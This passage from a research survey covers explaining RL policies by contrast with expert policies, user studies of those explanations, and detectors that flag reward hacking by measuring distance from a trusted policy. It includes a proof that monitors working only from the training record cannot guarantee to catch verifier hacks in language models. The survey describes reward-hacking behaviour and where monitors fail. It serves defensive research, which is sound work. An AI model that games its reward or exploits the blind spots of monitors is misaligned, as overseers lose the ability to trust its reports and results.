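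Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an example of how much shorter an answer can be when the question names an alternative. A programmed agent whose goal is to get coffee picks up its own staff card to get into the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons, including that Ann, who has a coffee machine, isn't in her office, and that it prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. Asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

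Winikoff also tested the answers on participants and found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive ones. These answers seemed to increase people's trust in the system and their confidence that it was correct. But more confidence in a faulty system doesn't help a developer find the fault, so the useful studies are those that check people's judgements against a known answer.

### Choosing the better Frogger player

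In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir asked 74 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the other watched DISAGREEMENTS clips showing both agents together. Each group saw two videos per pair of agents, since the DISAGREEMENTS clips came in two versions, one with each agent in the lead. Participants received $3, plus 10 cents for each correct choice.

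There were three agents. The expert had trained for 2,000 games and scored 110,000 on average. The second had also trained for 2,000 games but was worse at seeing oncoming cars, and scored 55,000. The third had trained for only 1,000 games and scored 50,000.

People who saw the joint clips did significantly better on all three pairs. Amitai and Amir report the size of the effect as a rank-biserial correlation. Pick one person at random from each group. The correlation is the chance that only the person with joint clips chose correctly, minus the chance that only the person with separate clips did. If the success rates are $p_J$ and $p_S$, this is

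$$p_J(1-p_S) - (1-p_J)\,p_S = p_J - p_S$$

so for a right-or-wrong answer the correlation equals the gap between the success rates.

| Pair of agents | Correlation | Gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and poor-sighted agent | 0.488 | 49 points |
| Expert and half-trained agent | 0.486 | 49 points |
| Poor-sighted and half-trained agent | 0.244 | 24 points |

These gaps are large, and they also show how badly people judged from separate summaries. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a gap of 49 points means that at most 51 per cent of the people with separate summaries chose the expert. They would have done about as well by tossing a coin, even though the expert scored twice as much as either rival.

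One clip in the expert's HIGHLIGHTS summary may explain much of this. It showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs, and several viewers took this as a sign that the agent was indecisive. Both of the 49-point gaps involve the expert. The 24-point gap doesn't, so it may be a better guide to what joint clips usually add. But Amitai and Amir estimated each agent's score from only ten games, so the difference between the two agents in that comparison, 55,000 versus 50,000, may not be reliable enough to show which is better.

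All the participants also judged the same few videos. Testing more people would give a more precise estimate of how well these videos work, but it wouldn't show whether the algorithm picks equally useful scenes for other agents. The agents had the same reward and differed only in training and vision, so the experiment tested how well people judge skill.

### Guessing the reward from the driving

Amitai and Amir's second experiment more closely resembles debugging a reward. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway and rewarded all of them for avoiding collisions. One was also rewarded for speed and keeping far from the car in front, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and the third for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. They then asked 45 people which of two agents showed a given trait more strongly, and took the correct answers from the reward functions.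 Every participant used both kinds of summary.

The results were mixed. People judged significantly better with joint clips when comparing the right-lane driver with the one that kept its distance from everyone (p = 0.014). But this was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping driver happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which made it look like the right-lane driver.

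The selection of joint clips was also unlucky. In the comparison between the other fast driver and the right-lane driver, some clips showed the fast driver with an empty lane ahead, so it could drive faster than the right-lane driver and seemed to care less about keeping its distance. On that question people did worse with the joint clips, though not significantly. Most participants found the two methods equally useful.

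Both mistakes happen because a reward for keeping a distance only affects behaviour when another car is present, so clips without one can't reveal it. To check whether the reward model accounts for the driver behind, a developer needs scenes that include one, and neither algorithm guarantees such scenes.

People also find it hard to infer a reward from watching a single agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's decisions and asked them to choose its goal from these four, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

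| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People shown the chart of expected rewards did well only on the agent that tried to die, which was the only one with negative rewards. When people were shown saliency maps, their most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. People were often overconfident, and when they were shown the sentence naming the next action, those who felt more confident were less likely to be right.

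A developer has a harder task than these participants because nobody supplies a list of four possible rewards. But a developer with an expert has an example of what the agent should have done, which the participants lacked. Towers and colleagues didn't test whether such an example helps.

### Judging whether an update helped

After correcting a reward model and retraining the agent, a developer has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a similar decision in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They recruited 308 people and excluded 28, leaving 280.

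The agent moved around a small grid with coloured balls and lava. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for each step onto lava and 0.1 for every move. Participants learned these values and practised the game. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected any move they disagreed with. The program searched a set of ready-made policies for the one that best matched all the corrections so far, and offered it as an update. The instructions included a warning that an update could make the agent worse.

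One group saw no demonstration, and the program adopted every update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They differed only in the board on which the policies played:

- the board that the participant had just corrected
- a random board
- the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

Solomon and colleagues then checked each choice against the policies' average scores over 18 boards. People who saw the largest difference were right significantly more often than any other group. People who had watched the corrected board were best at judging which policy was better on that board alone, but their lead over the group with no demonstration wasn't significant.

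The results for harmful updates matter most for debugging. When the new policy was worse across the 18 boards, 72.7 per cent of the people who saw the largest difference rejected it, compared with 42.0 per cent of those who saw the corrected board. The corrected board can mislead people because an update can fix the moves they corrected and fail elsewhere. People may also have expected their own corrections to help, and a developer who has just repaired a reward model will probably have the same bias.

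Satisfaction was a poor guide in this study too. The two groups rated the demonstrations similarly overall, and people who watched the corrected board were more likely to feel they could see how their feedback had changed the agent.

This is the most relevant of the three papers for reward faults. Solomon and colleagues trained each policy to convergence on different reward values for the balls and the lava, so a policy that scored badly was usually a capable agent with the wrong reward rather than a poorly trained one. The study also isolates the effect of choosing the right scene, because the random board had the same side-by-side display and led to significantly worse judgements. The Frogger experiment changed both the scenes and the display, so we can't tell which helped.

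### Choosing scenes without the true reward

But Solomon and colleagues' program used the true reward to find the board with the largest difference, and the participants knew the true reward when they judged it. Someone debugging a reward model has no formula for the true reward, and using the suspect reward model to choose the board instead could hide the fault.

Suppose the reward model leaves out the penalty for lava. On one board, the old policy takes ten extra steps to go around the lava, while the new one crosses two lava tiles. On another board, the two policies behave the same except that the new one collects a blue ball the old one misses.

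| Board | New policy's gain, true reward | New policy's gain, faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses two lava tiles | 1 − 6 = −5 | +1 |
| Collects an extra blue ball | +4 | +4 |

Ranking scenes by the true reward selects the lava board, where the viewer can see the harm, while ranking them by the faulty model selects the board with the blue ball, where the new policy looks like a clear improvement. This is another reason to rank scenes with an independent expert's values, though no user study seems to have tested whether people judge as well with scenes chosen this way.

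A board with a large difference can also give the wrong impression of the average. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the eighteenth. It is better by 0.39 points on average, but the program shows only the board where the update does worse. Someone deciding whether to adopt the policy might wrongly reject it, although that board is the right one to show someone looking for faults.

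### Describing a policy by how it differs

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested written descriptions of differences instead of clips. Participants predicted where an agent called Bob would move in a 20-by-20 maze. They first memorised the policy of another player, Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if the way is blocked.

Participants then used decision trees to predict Bob's moves. A complete tree gave Bob's action at the end of every branch. A difference tree gave Bob's action only where it differed from Alice's, and marked the other branches as the same as Alice's. Both kinds of tree came in a small size, with 4 or 5 endpoints, and a large size, with 9 or 10.

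Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people and excluded 36 (41 per cent) for failing the practice questions twice. The results therefore apply to people who are fairly comfortable with such trees, which may suit a study meant to inform developers. The remaining 51 people answered four questions with each type of tree. The instructions put accuracy before speed.

In the table, a negative $t$ statistic means that people answered faster with the complete tree.

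| Complete tree | Difference tree | $t$ for response time | Which felt easier | Correct, complete | Correct, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | −1.99 | complete | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | −3.03 (significant) | complete | 83% | 72% |
| large | large | −4.33 (significant) | no significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| large | small | 0.41 | no significant difference | 84% | 92% |

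When the complete tree was no larger than the difference tree, people answered significantly faster with it, found it easier, or both. The difference tree never did significantly better on any measure, even when it was half the size of the complete tree. None of the differences in accuracy were significant, though people gave more correct answers with the difference tree only in the one condition where it was smaller.

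All the trees in this experiment were small enough to fit on a screen. A complete tree for a driving policy could need thousands of endpoints, while the difference from an expert might fit on a page. Narayanan and colleagues expect that difference trees would do better if the complete trees were much larger. Their result is good evidence that people aren't naturally better at using contrastive descriptions, but weak evidence about policies too complex to describe in full.

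### Why the results differ

| Study | What people had to do | What they saw | Did they have to remember another policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | choose the better agent | video | not with joint clips | joint clips were better |
| Solomon and colleagues | keep or reject an update | side-by-side play | no | largest difference was best across boards |
| Narayanan and colleagues | predict one agent's action | decision tree | yes, with difference trees | complete trees were as good or better |

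The difference in task probably explains most of the conflict. To predict Bob's move, a person with a complete tree follows one branch and reads the answer. With a difference tree, the same person may reach "same as Alice" and then have to work out what Alice would do. The comparison with Alice doesn't help here, because the question is only about Bob.

Someone choosing between two agents needs to know how they differ. For the merging car, a difference tree could have two endpoints: merge in front if there is a car alongside, and otherwise do the same as the expert. This tree is poor for predicting how the car will behave at a red light, since the reader would have to know what the expert does there, but it shows immediately where to look for a fault. With complete trees, the developer would have to read both to find the difference. Narayanan and colleagues didn't ask their participants where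 Bob and Alice differed, and it would be surprising if participants had answered that question better with the complete tree.

The format also matters. A clip shows what happens after the two policies diverge, so a Frogger viewer can see which frog gets further. A tree gives only the action, so a reader who learns that the car merges in front has to imagine the driver behind braking. But five clips can't cover every kind of disagreement, as the highway experiment showed. A developer could use short rules, like those of Yao and colleagues, to list the regions where the policies differ, then watch a few clips from each. This seems sensible given the user studies, but none of them tested it.

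Memory is a plausible third explanation. Viewers of joint clips saw both agents on the screen, while people with separate summaries had to remember one agent as they watched the other. In the maze, the difference tree was the format that relied on memory. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have slowed people down, but their data don't clearly support this. When they tested people's recall halfway through, 98 per cent gave the right answer. They also list a test of the "contrast reference impact", which appears to compare questions that sent people back to Alice's policy with questions that didn't, and the difference was not significant ($t$ = 0.52). Perhaps a tree with two kinds of endpoint was harder to read, whichever kind people reached.

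In a real debugging task, how much a reviewer must remember depends on who or what the expert is. A driving instructor already knows how to merge, but a developer comparing a policy with an earlier model may not know what the earlier model would do. In that case, showing both policies' actions is safer than writing "same as before".

### Do comparisons help developers find reward faults?

No study published by December 2026 seems to have tested whether professional developers find faults in a reward model faster, or more often, when they can compare the learned policy with a known expert. The closest experiments each lack an important part of that test.

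*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* has the right kind of participants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. The practitioners could watch 12 recorded runs and see how an expert ranked them. In some rounds they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the expert. When neither ranking has ties, the score is

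$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of runs that the reward function and the expert rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a driving reward that gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

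Without the score, the practitioners chose the reward function that produced the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. This suggests that even experienced people can't reliably judge a reward function by reading it. With the score, the practitioners chose correctly 93 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings.

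The test favored the score, however, because the "expert" was the same performance formula that determined which choice was correct. Participants could do well by picking the higher number without understanding what was wrong with the other reward function. They also compared rankings of runs rather than two policies acting from the same state.

In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), Amitai, Amir and Avni gave people the right task, finding an agent's faults, but with only one policy. Those who could search for particular kinds of behaviour did better than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, and they were more willing to revise their first guess. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, add that the HIGHLIGHTS viewers had more correct first guesses, and that the searchers did better only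 once they could check theirs. This suggests that after seeing the first few disagreements, a developer should be able to request more of a certain kind, such as every merge with a car close behind.

A direct test would be expensive. Suppose half of developers find a planted reward fault within an hour when they study only the agent, and 70 per cent find it when they can also see an expert. A study would need about 90 developers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. It should also include agents whose reward is correct but whose training was cut short, to check whether comparisons lead people to blame the reward for failures it didn't cause.

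Rachum and colleagues propose using a language model in place of the developer. It would receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then try to repair the agent. The planned faults include errors in the reward, such as cutting the reward for a large treasure from 10 points to 1.5, so that the agent stays near small treasures. Apart from limits at 0 and 1, the score for a repair is

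$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where the three terms are the performance of the repaired agent, the broken agent and an agent without the fault. If the broken agent scores 20, the fault-free one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair earns 0.75. If the language model achieves 0.6 with no explanation method at all, the method gets credit for only 0.15.

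This would measure the right outcome, since an explanation counts as useful only if it leads to a better agent. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom that isn't the cause. But they have published only the design. Also, a method that helps a language model read data may not help a person watching clips.

The benchmark's list of methods to test includes HIGHLIGHTS, saliency maps and decision trees, but nothing that compares two trained policies. Such a method would be easy to add, because the benchmark already needs a fault-free agent to calculate the score, and that agent could serve as the known expert. It would be an unusually good expert, though, because it would differ from the broken agent only in the planted fault and the randomness of training. A human driver or an earlier model would differ in many other ways,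 and the developer would have to sort through those differences too.

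## Distance from a trusted policy as an alarm for reward hacking

Developers may save hundreds of versions of an agent during training, but a person can review only a few. An automatic alarm could measure how far each version's behaviour is from a trusted policy's and flag the distant ones for inspection. This distance is one number for a whole policy, whereas DISAGREEMENTS and similar methods locate single states.

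### A car that won't merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed this detection task after finding that reward hacking can appear with little warning. They trained agents on nine imperfect rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The faults that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later repaired, including the blocked on-ramp, came from this work.

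In that simulation, cars on a ramp try to join a motorway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the learned policy controls one on the ramp. The developers want short journeys, but the training reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learn to merge, which slows the motorway traffic a little, while larger ones learn to stop on the ramp.

Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging slows all of them from 30 to 27 metres per second. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other 19 keep going at 30 and the average speed is 28.5. The reward is therefore higher when the car stops, even though its passengers never arrive.

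Five of the nine rewards caused the true reward to fall as agents became more capable. In four of these cases, the agents' behaviour changed at a certain network size and the true reward dropped sharply. Results from smaller networks wouldn't have predicted the change, so a developer would have to check each new policy.

### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan and colleagues turned this check into a benchmark called Polynomaly. A detector must classify a policy as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. For comparison, it is given a trusted policy, which people have verified earns an acceptable but not maximal true reward. The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, because these did reasonably well without hacking. One author labelled the other policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones.

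The paper also tests some simple detectors, which work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy, five times for traffic or 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, look up the probabilities that each policy gives to the possible actions in the state the unknown policy has reached.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Score the policy by the mean of these distances, or by their range, which is the largest minus the smallest.

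If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The other measure is the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Both are zero when the probabilities are the same. The first is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and the second is at most 1.

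Suppose that at the end of the ramp the unknown policy stops with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, while the trusted policy does the reverse. Averaging the two policies gives each action a probability of 0.5. The two halves of the Jensen–Shannon formula are equal, so the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$. The Hellinger distance is $(\sqrt{0.9} - \sqrt{0.1})^2 = 0.4$.

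### How well the detectors did

The main measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 per cent.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies | Problematic | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
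| Ramp, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, speed in place of journey time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the fault that stops the car on the ramp, the two detectors based on means did little better than guessing. A developer facing a new task wouldn't know which detector to choose.

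There are too few policies to show much more than that. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 pairs. A score of 81.0 per cent means that the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly, and 76.2 per cent means that it ordered 16 correctly. A detector that ranked these ten policies at random would get 17 or more pairs right about 9 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task. A detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, because seven of the ten are problematic.

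### Why distance in actions misleads

Many small differences can produce the same average as one large difference. A traffic run lasts 270 steps and the detector compares the policies every ten steps, which gives 27 comparisons. Suppose a hacking policy matches the trusted one in 26 of them and has a divergence of 0.37 in the other, as in the ramp example. Its mean divergence is 0.014. A harmless policy might choose between two equally good actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trusted policy uses 0.4 and 0.6. If it does this in all 27 comparisons, its mean is 0.020, so it looks more suspicious than the hacking policy.

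The range correctly separates the two policies in this example, since it is 0.37 for the hacking policy and zero for the harmless one. But a car that stays on the ramp for the whole run, with a divergence of 0.37 every time, also has a range of zero.

A few unusual actions may also be enough to cause a large effect. In the pandemic simulation, the agent can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. The hacking policy raises them early. If both policies then mostly keep the level unchanged, their actions look alike even though the hacking policy's restrictions are much stricter. This may be why the range did so much better than the means on that task.

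Even a perfect measure of distance from the trusted policy can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because the trusted policy isn't the best possible and any policy that improves on it has to behave differently. The trusted policy's advantage function does distinguish them, but the developer can use it only if they have that policy's Q-values.

### Comparing where the policies go

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example in which small differences in actions add up. A policy that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient is rewarded for saving money. At each decision, it is only a little more likely than the trusted policy to give slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The difference between the two policies is therefore much larger when measured by glucose levels than by actions.

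They therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The paper also uses the trusted policy to define reward hacking. A reward model counts as a reasonable proxy if its scores correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. This threshold is clear, but it is low if the trusted policy performs poorly.

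The definition allows the reward model to be badly wrong about things the trusted policy rarely does. Suppose a trusted driver merges behind on 79 per cent of attempts, gives up after six seconds on 20 per cent, and cuts in on 1 per cent. The true rewards are 4, −6 and −1 respectively, and the reward model gives 4, −6 and 7. The correlation is 0.98, even though the reward model gives its highest reward to cutting in, the worst kind of driving in the original merge example.

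### A guarantee for policies that stay close

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how a policy's true reward compares with the trusted policy's. Let $r$ be the correlation between the reward model and the true reward under the trusted policy $\pi_0$. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the trusted policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain according to the reward model. Both gains are differences in average reward per step, weighted by the occupancy measure, and each is divided by that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. The theorem is

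$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0} - 1$ over the states and actions that the new policy visits. It becomes large if the new policy often does something the trusted policy seldom does.

The derivation of the limit starts by scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the reward model's score then leaves an error with mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The theorem subtracts this worst case from the gain in the reward model's score.

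In the merge example, each run has one decision, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each manoeuvre. The table gives all the changes in points, without dividing by the standard deviations.

| New policy | $\chi^2$ | Gain under the reward model | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always merges behind | 0.27 | +1.97 | at least +1.58 | +2.05 |
| always cuts in | 99 | +4.97 | at least −2.97 | −2.95 |

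The theorem guarantees that always merging behind is an improvement, even though the reward model is faulty. It does not guarantee the same for always cutting in, which has a larger gain under the reward model.

The theorem can show that a policy is safe, but a policy that fails the test may still be better than the trusted one. If the new policy does anything that the trusted policy never does, $\chi^2$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. The developer also needs to know $r$, which depends on the true reward. People could estimate $r$ by scoring a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour, but the sample would have to include the rare cases where the reward model is wrong.

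Laidlaw and colleagues prove that distances between action probabilities can't give a similar guarantee in general. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the agent starts in a good state, and one of its actions takes it to a bad state that it can never leave. The trusted policy takes that action with probability 0.01 at each step, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.02. The Hellinger distance between them is 0.0009, but with a discount of 0.99, the share of time the agent spends in the good state falls from about a half to about a third.

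The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because both models get the same prompts and only their answers can differ.

### Using the distance in training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the distances as penalties during training. They trained a classifier to distinguish the learned policy's states and actions from the trusted policy's, used its output to estimate $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$, and subtracted a penalty from the reward where this ratio was high. In three tasks, the trusted policies imitated a standard driving model, a conventional insulin controller, and a mixture of real and hand-written pandemic strategies. In a fourth, a robot watered tomatoes in a small grid world.

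The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on action distance | Penalty on occupancy distance | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
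| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalty columns use the $\chi^2$ measure. Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the trusted policy. The occupancy penalty outperformed the action penalty on all four tasks, by a wide margin on the insulin and tomato tasks.

These results are good evidence that occupancy captures something that action distance misses. But the table shows each method at its best penalty weight, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. For insulin, a weight of 0.01 gave about −47.5, while 0.001 gave −127.0 and 0.05 gave −113.3, both much worse than the trusted policy. A developer who couldn't measure the true reward might easily choose one of the two worse weights.

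The experiments also don't measure how often an occupancy-based alarm would go off for a harmless policy. The classifier could serve as an alarm, with the advantage of showing which states and actions are unusual, but it would flag good changes as well as bad ones.

### Detectors from 2025

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is still standard when developers train language models from human feedback, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A newer detector measures distance in the reward model's internal representation of an answer instead of in the probabilities of words. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. Each answer then becomes a list of numbers, $h$. The reference model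 is the language model before reinforcement learning, and its answers have a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer:

$$D^2 = (h - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m)$$

If each answer were described by a single number, $D$ would be how many standard deviations that number is from the mean. The detector flags an answer if only a small share of the reference model's answers, for example less than 1 per cent, would have a distance at least that large. The share of answers it flags measures how severe the hacking is.

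Miao and colleagues report that hacked answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal answers from the trained model stayed close to the reference. If this holds generally, the detector avoids many of the false alarms other distances would cause. However, they used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked, so the result depends partly on its judgement. The detector also relies on features learned by the reward model. If the human judgements never reflected some kind of harm, as with the driver behind the merging car, training does not push the reward model to represent it.

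Some detectors don't use a reference policy. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six tests. On episodes labelled by experts, 78.4 per cent of the episodes the combined system flagged were hacking, and it found 81.7 per cent of the hacking episodes. But two of the tests compare the training reward with the true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. Another learns which sequences of three actions are normal, so it needs examples of good behaviour, which play much the same role as a trusted policy.

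### What the training record can't show

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (September 2026) prove that without outside information, no monitor can be guaranteed to detect reward hacking, even with a complete record of training. They study language models trained with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. A hack is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

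Suppose the same verifier is used in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the verifier's decisions, so with the same random choices it produces the same answers, rewards and model parameters in both worlds. A monitor that uses only this record must behave the same way in both. If it raises an alarm in the world with hacks, it also raises a false alarm in the world without them.

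Even when we know that some hacks exist, the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no change to training based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers. The same applies to the merging car, because its training record is identical whether or not people mind the braking.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible case, but a monitor may still work well when hacks happen to look unusual. The result also shows that a reference policy has to add information about which answers are right that isn't in the training record. The model's original parameters are already in that record, so measuring the distance from them adds none. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* is consistent with this because it assumes a known correlation between the reward model and the true reward, which the training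 record doesn't contain.

With a trusted policy, we also know that its behaviour is good. How much this helps depends on the task. If a sum has only one right answer and the trusted model gives 12, then 15 is wrong even if the verifier accepts it. But a programming task has many correct solutions, so somebody has to check whether a program that differs from the trusted model's is a hack or a better solution.

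Moya and colleagues tested such checks on a small language model that had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the training, 95.2 per cent were correct. A developer could instead start by checking the answers that differ most from a trusted model's, but would still need some random checks to catch hacks that look ordinary.

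## Recorded human experts: cases from medicine and driving

When the experts are doctors in an intensive care unit, a developer can't run two policies from the same state, because each patient received only one course of treatment. The developer has only a record of measurements, doses and deaths. The AI Clinician, a system that learned from such records, went through nearly a full debugging cycle. Its developers compared it with doctors, critics reported dangerous behaviour in a rebuilt version, and some of the developers later changed the reward and tested the system again.

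### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors are uncertain how much of each a particular patient needs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy to choose the doses, using 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital in the public MIMIC-III database.

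Their program divided each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements to sort the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states. Each drug had five dose levels, including none, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. The program counted how often each action led from one state to another, left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model.

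Komorowski and colleagues then compared the policy with doctors' decisions in 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, but would have received them 30 per cent of the time under the policy. The doctors' vasopressor dose was close to the recommended one in 58 per cent of cases, and their fluid dose in 36 per cent. When the vasopressor doses differed, the doctors' dose was lower in three-quarters of cases.

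These figures show where the two policies differ, but not which one was right. Testing the learned policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the researchers estimated its value from the records.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain its difficulties using the same sepsis problem, and three of the AI Clinician's developers are among the co-authors. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

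$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the learned policy would choose the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would. The estimated value of the learned policy is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If doctors give a certain dose to half of similar patients and the learned policy always gives it, that step doubles the record's weight. If the learned policy never gives that dose, the record's weight is zero, so the whole stay doesn't count toward the average, whether the patient lived or died.

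The estimate therefore depends on patients whose doctors happened to follow the policy at every step. If doctors choose the policy's dose half the time, a stay of 13 steps, the average in Gottesman and colleagues' data, has a 1 in 8,192 chance of matching throughout. Shorter stays are more likely to match. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

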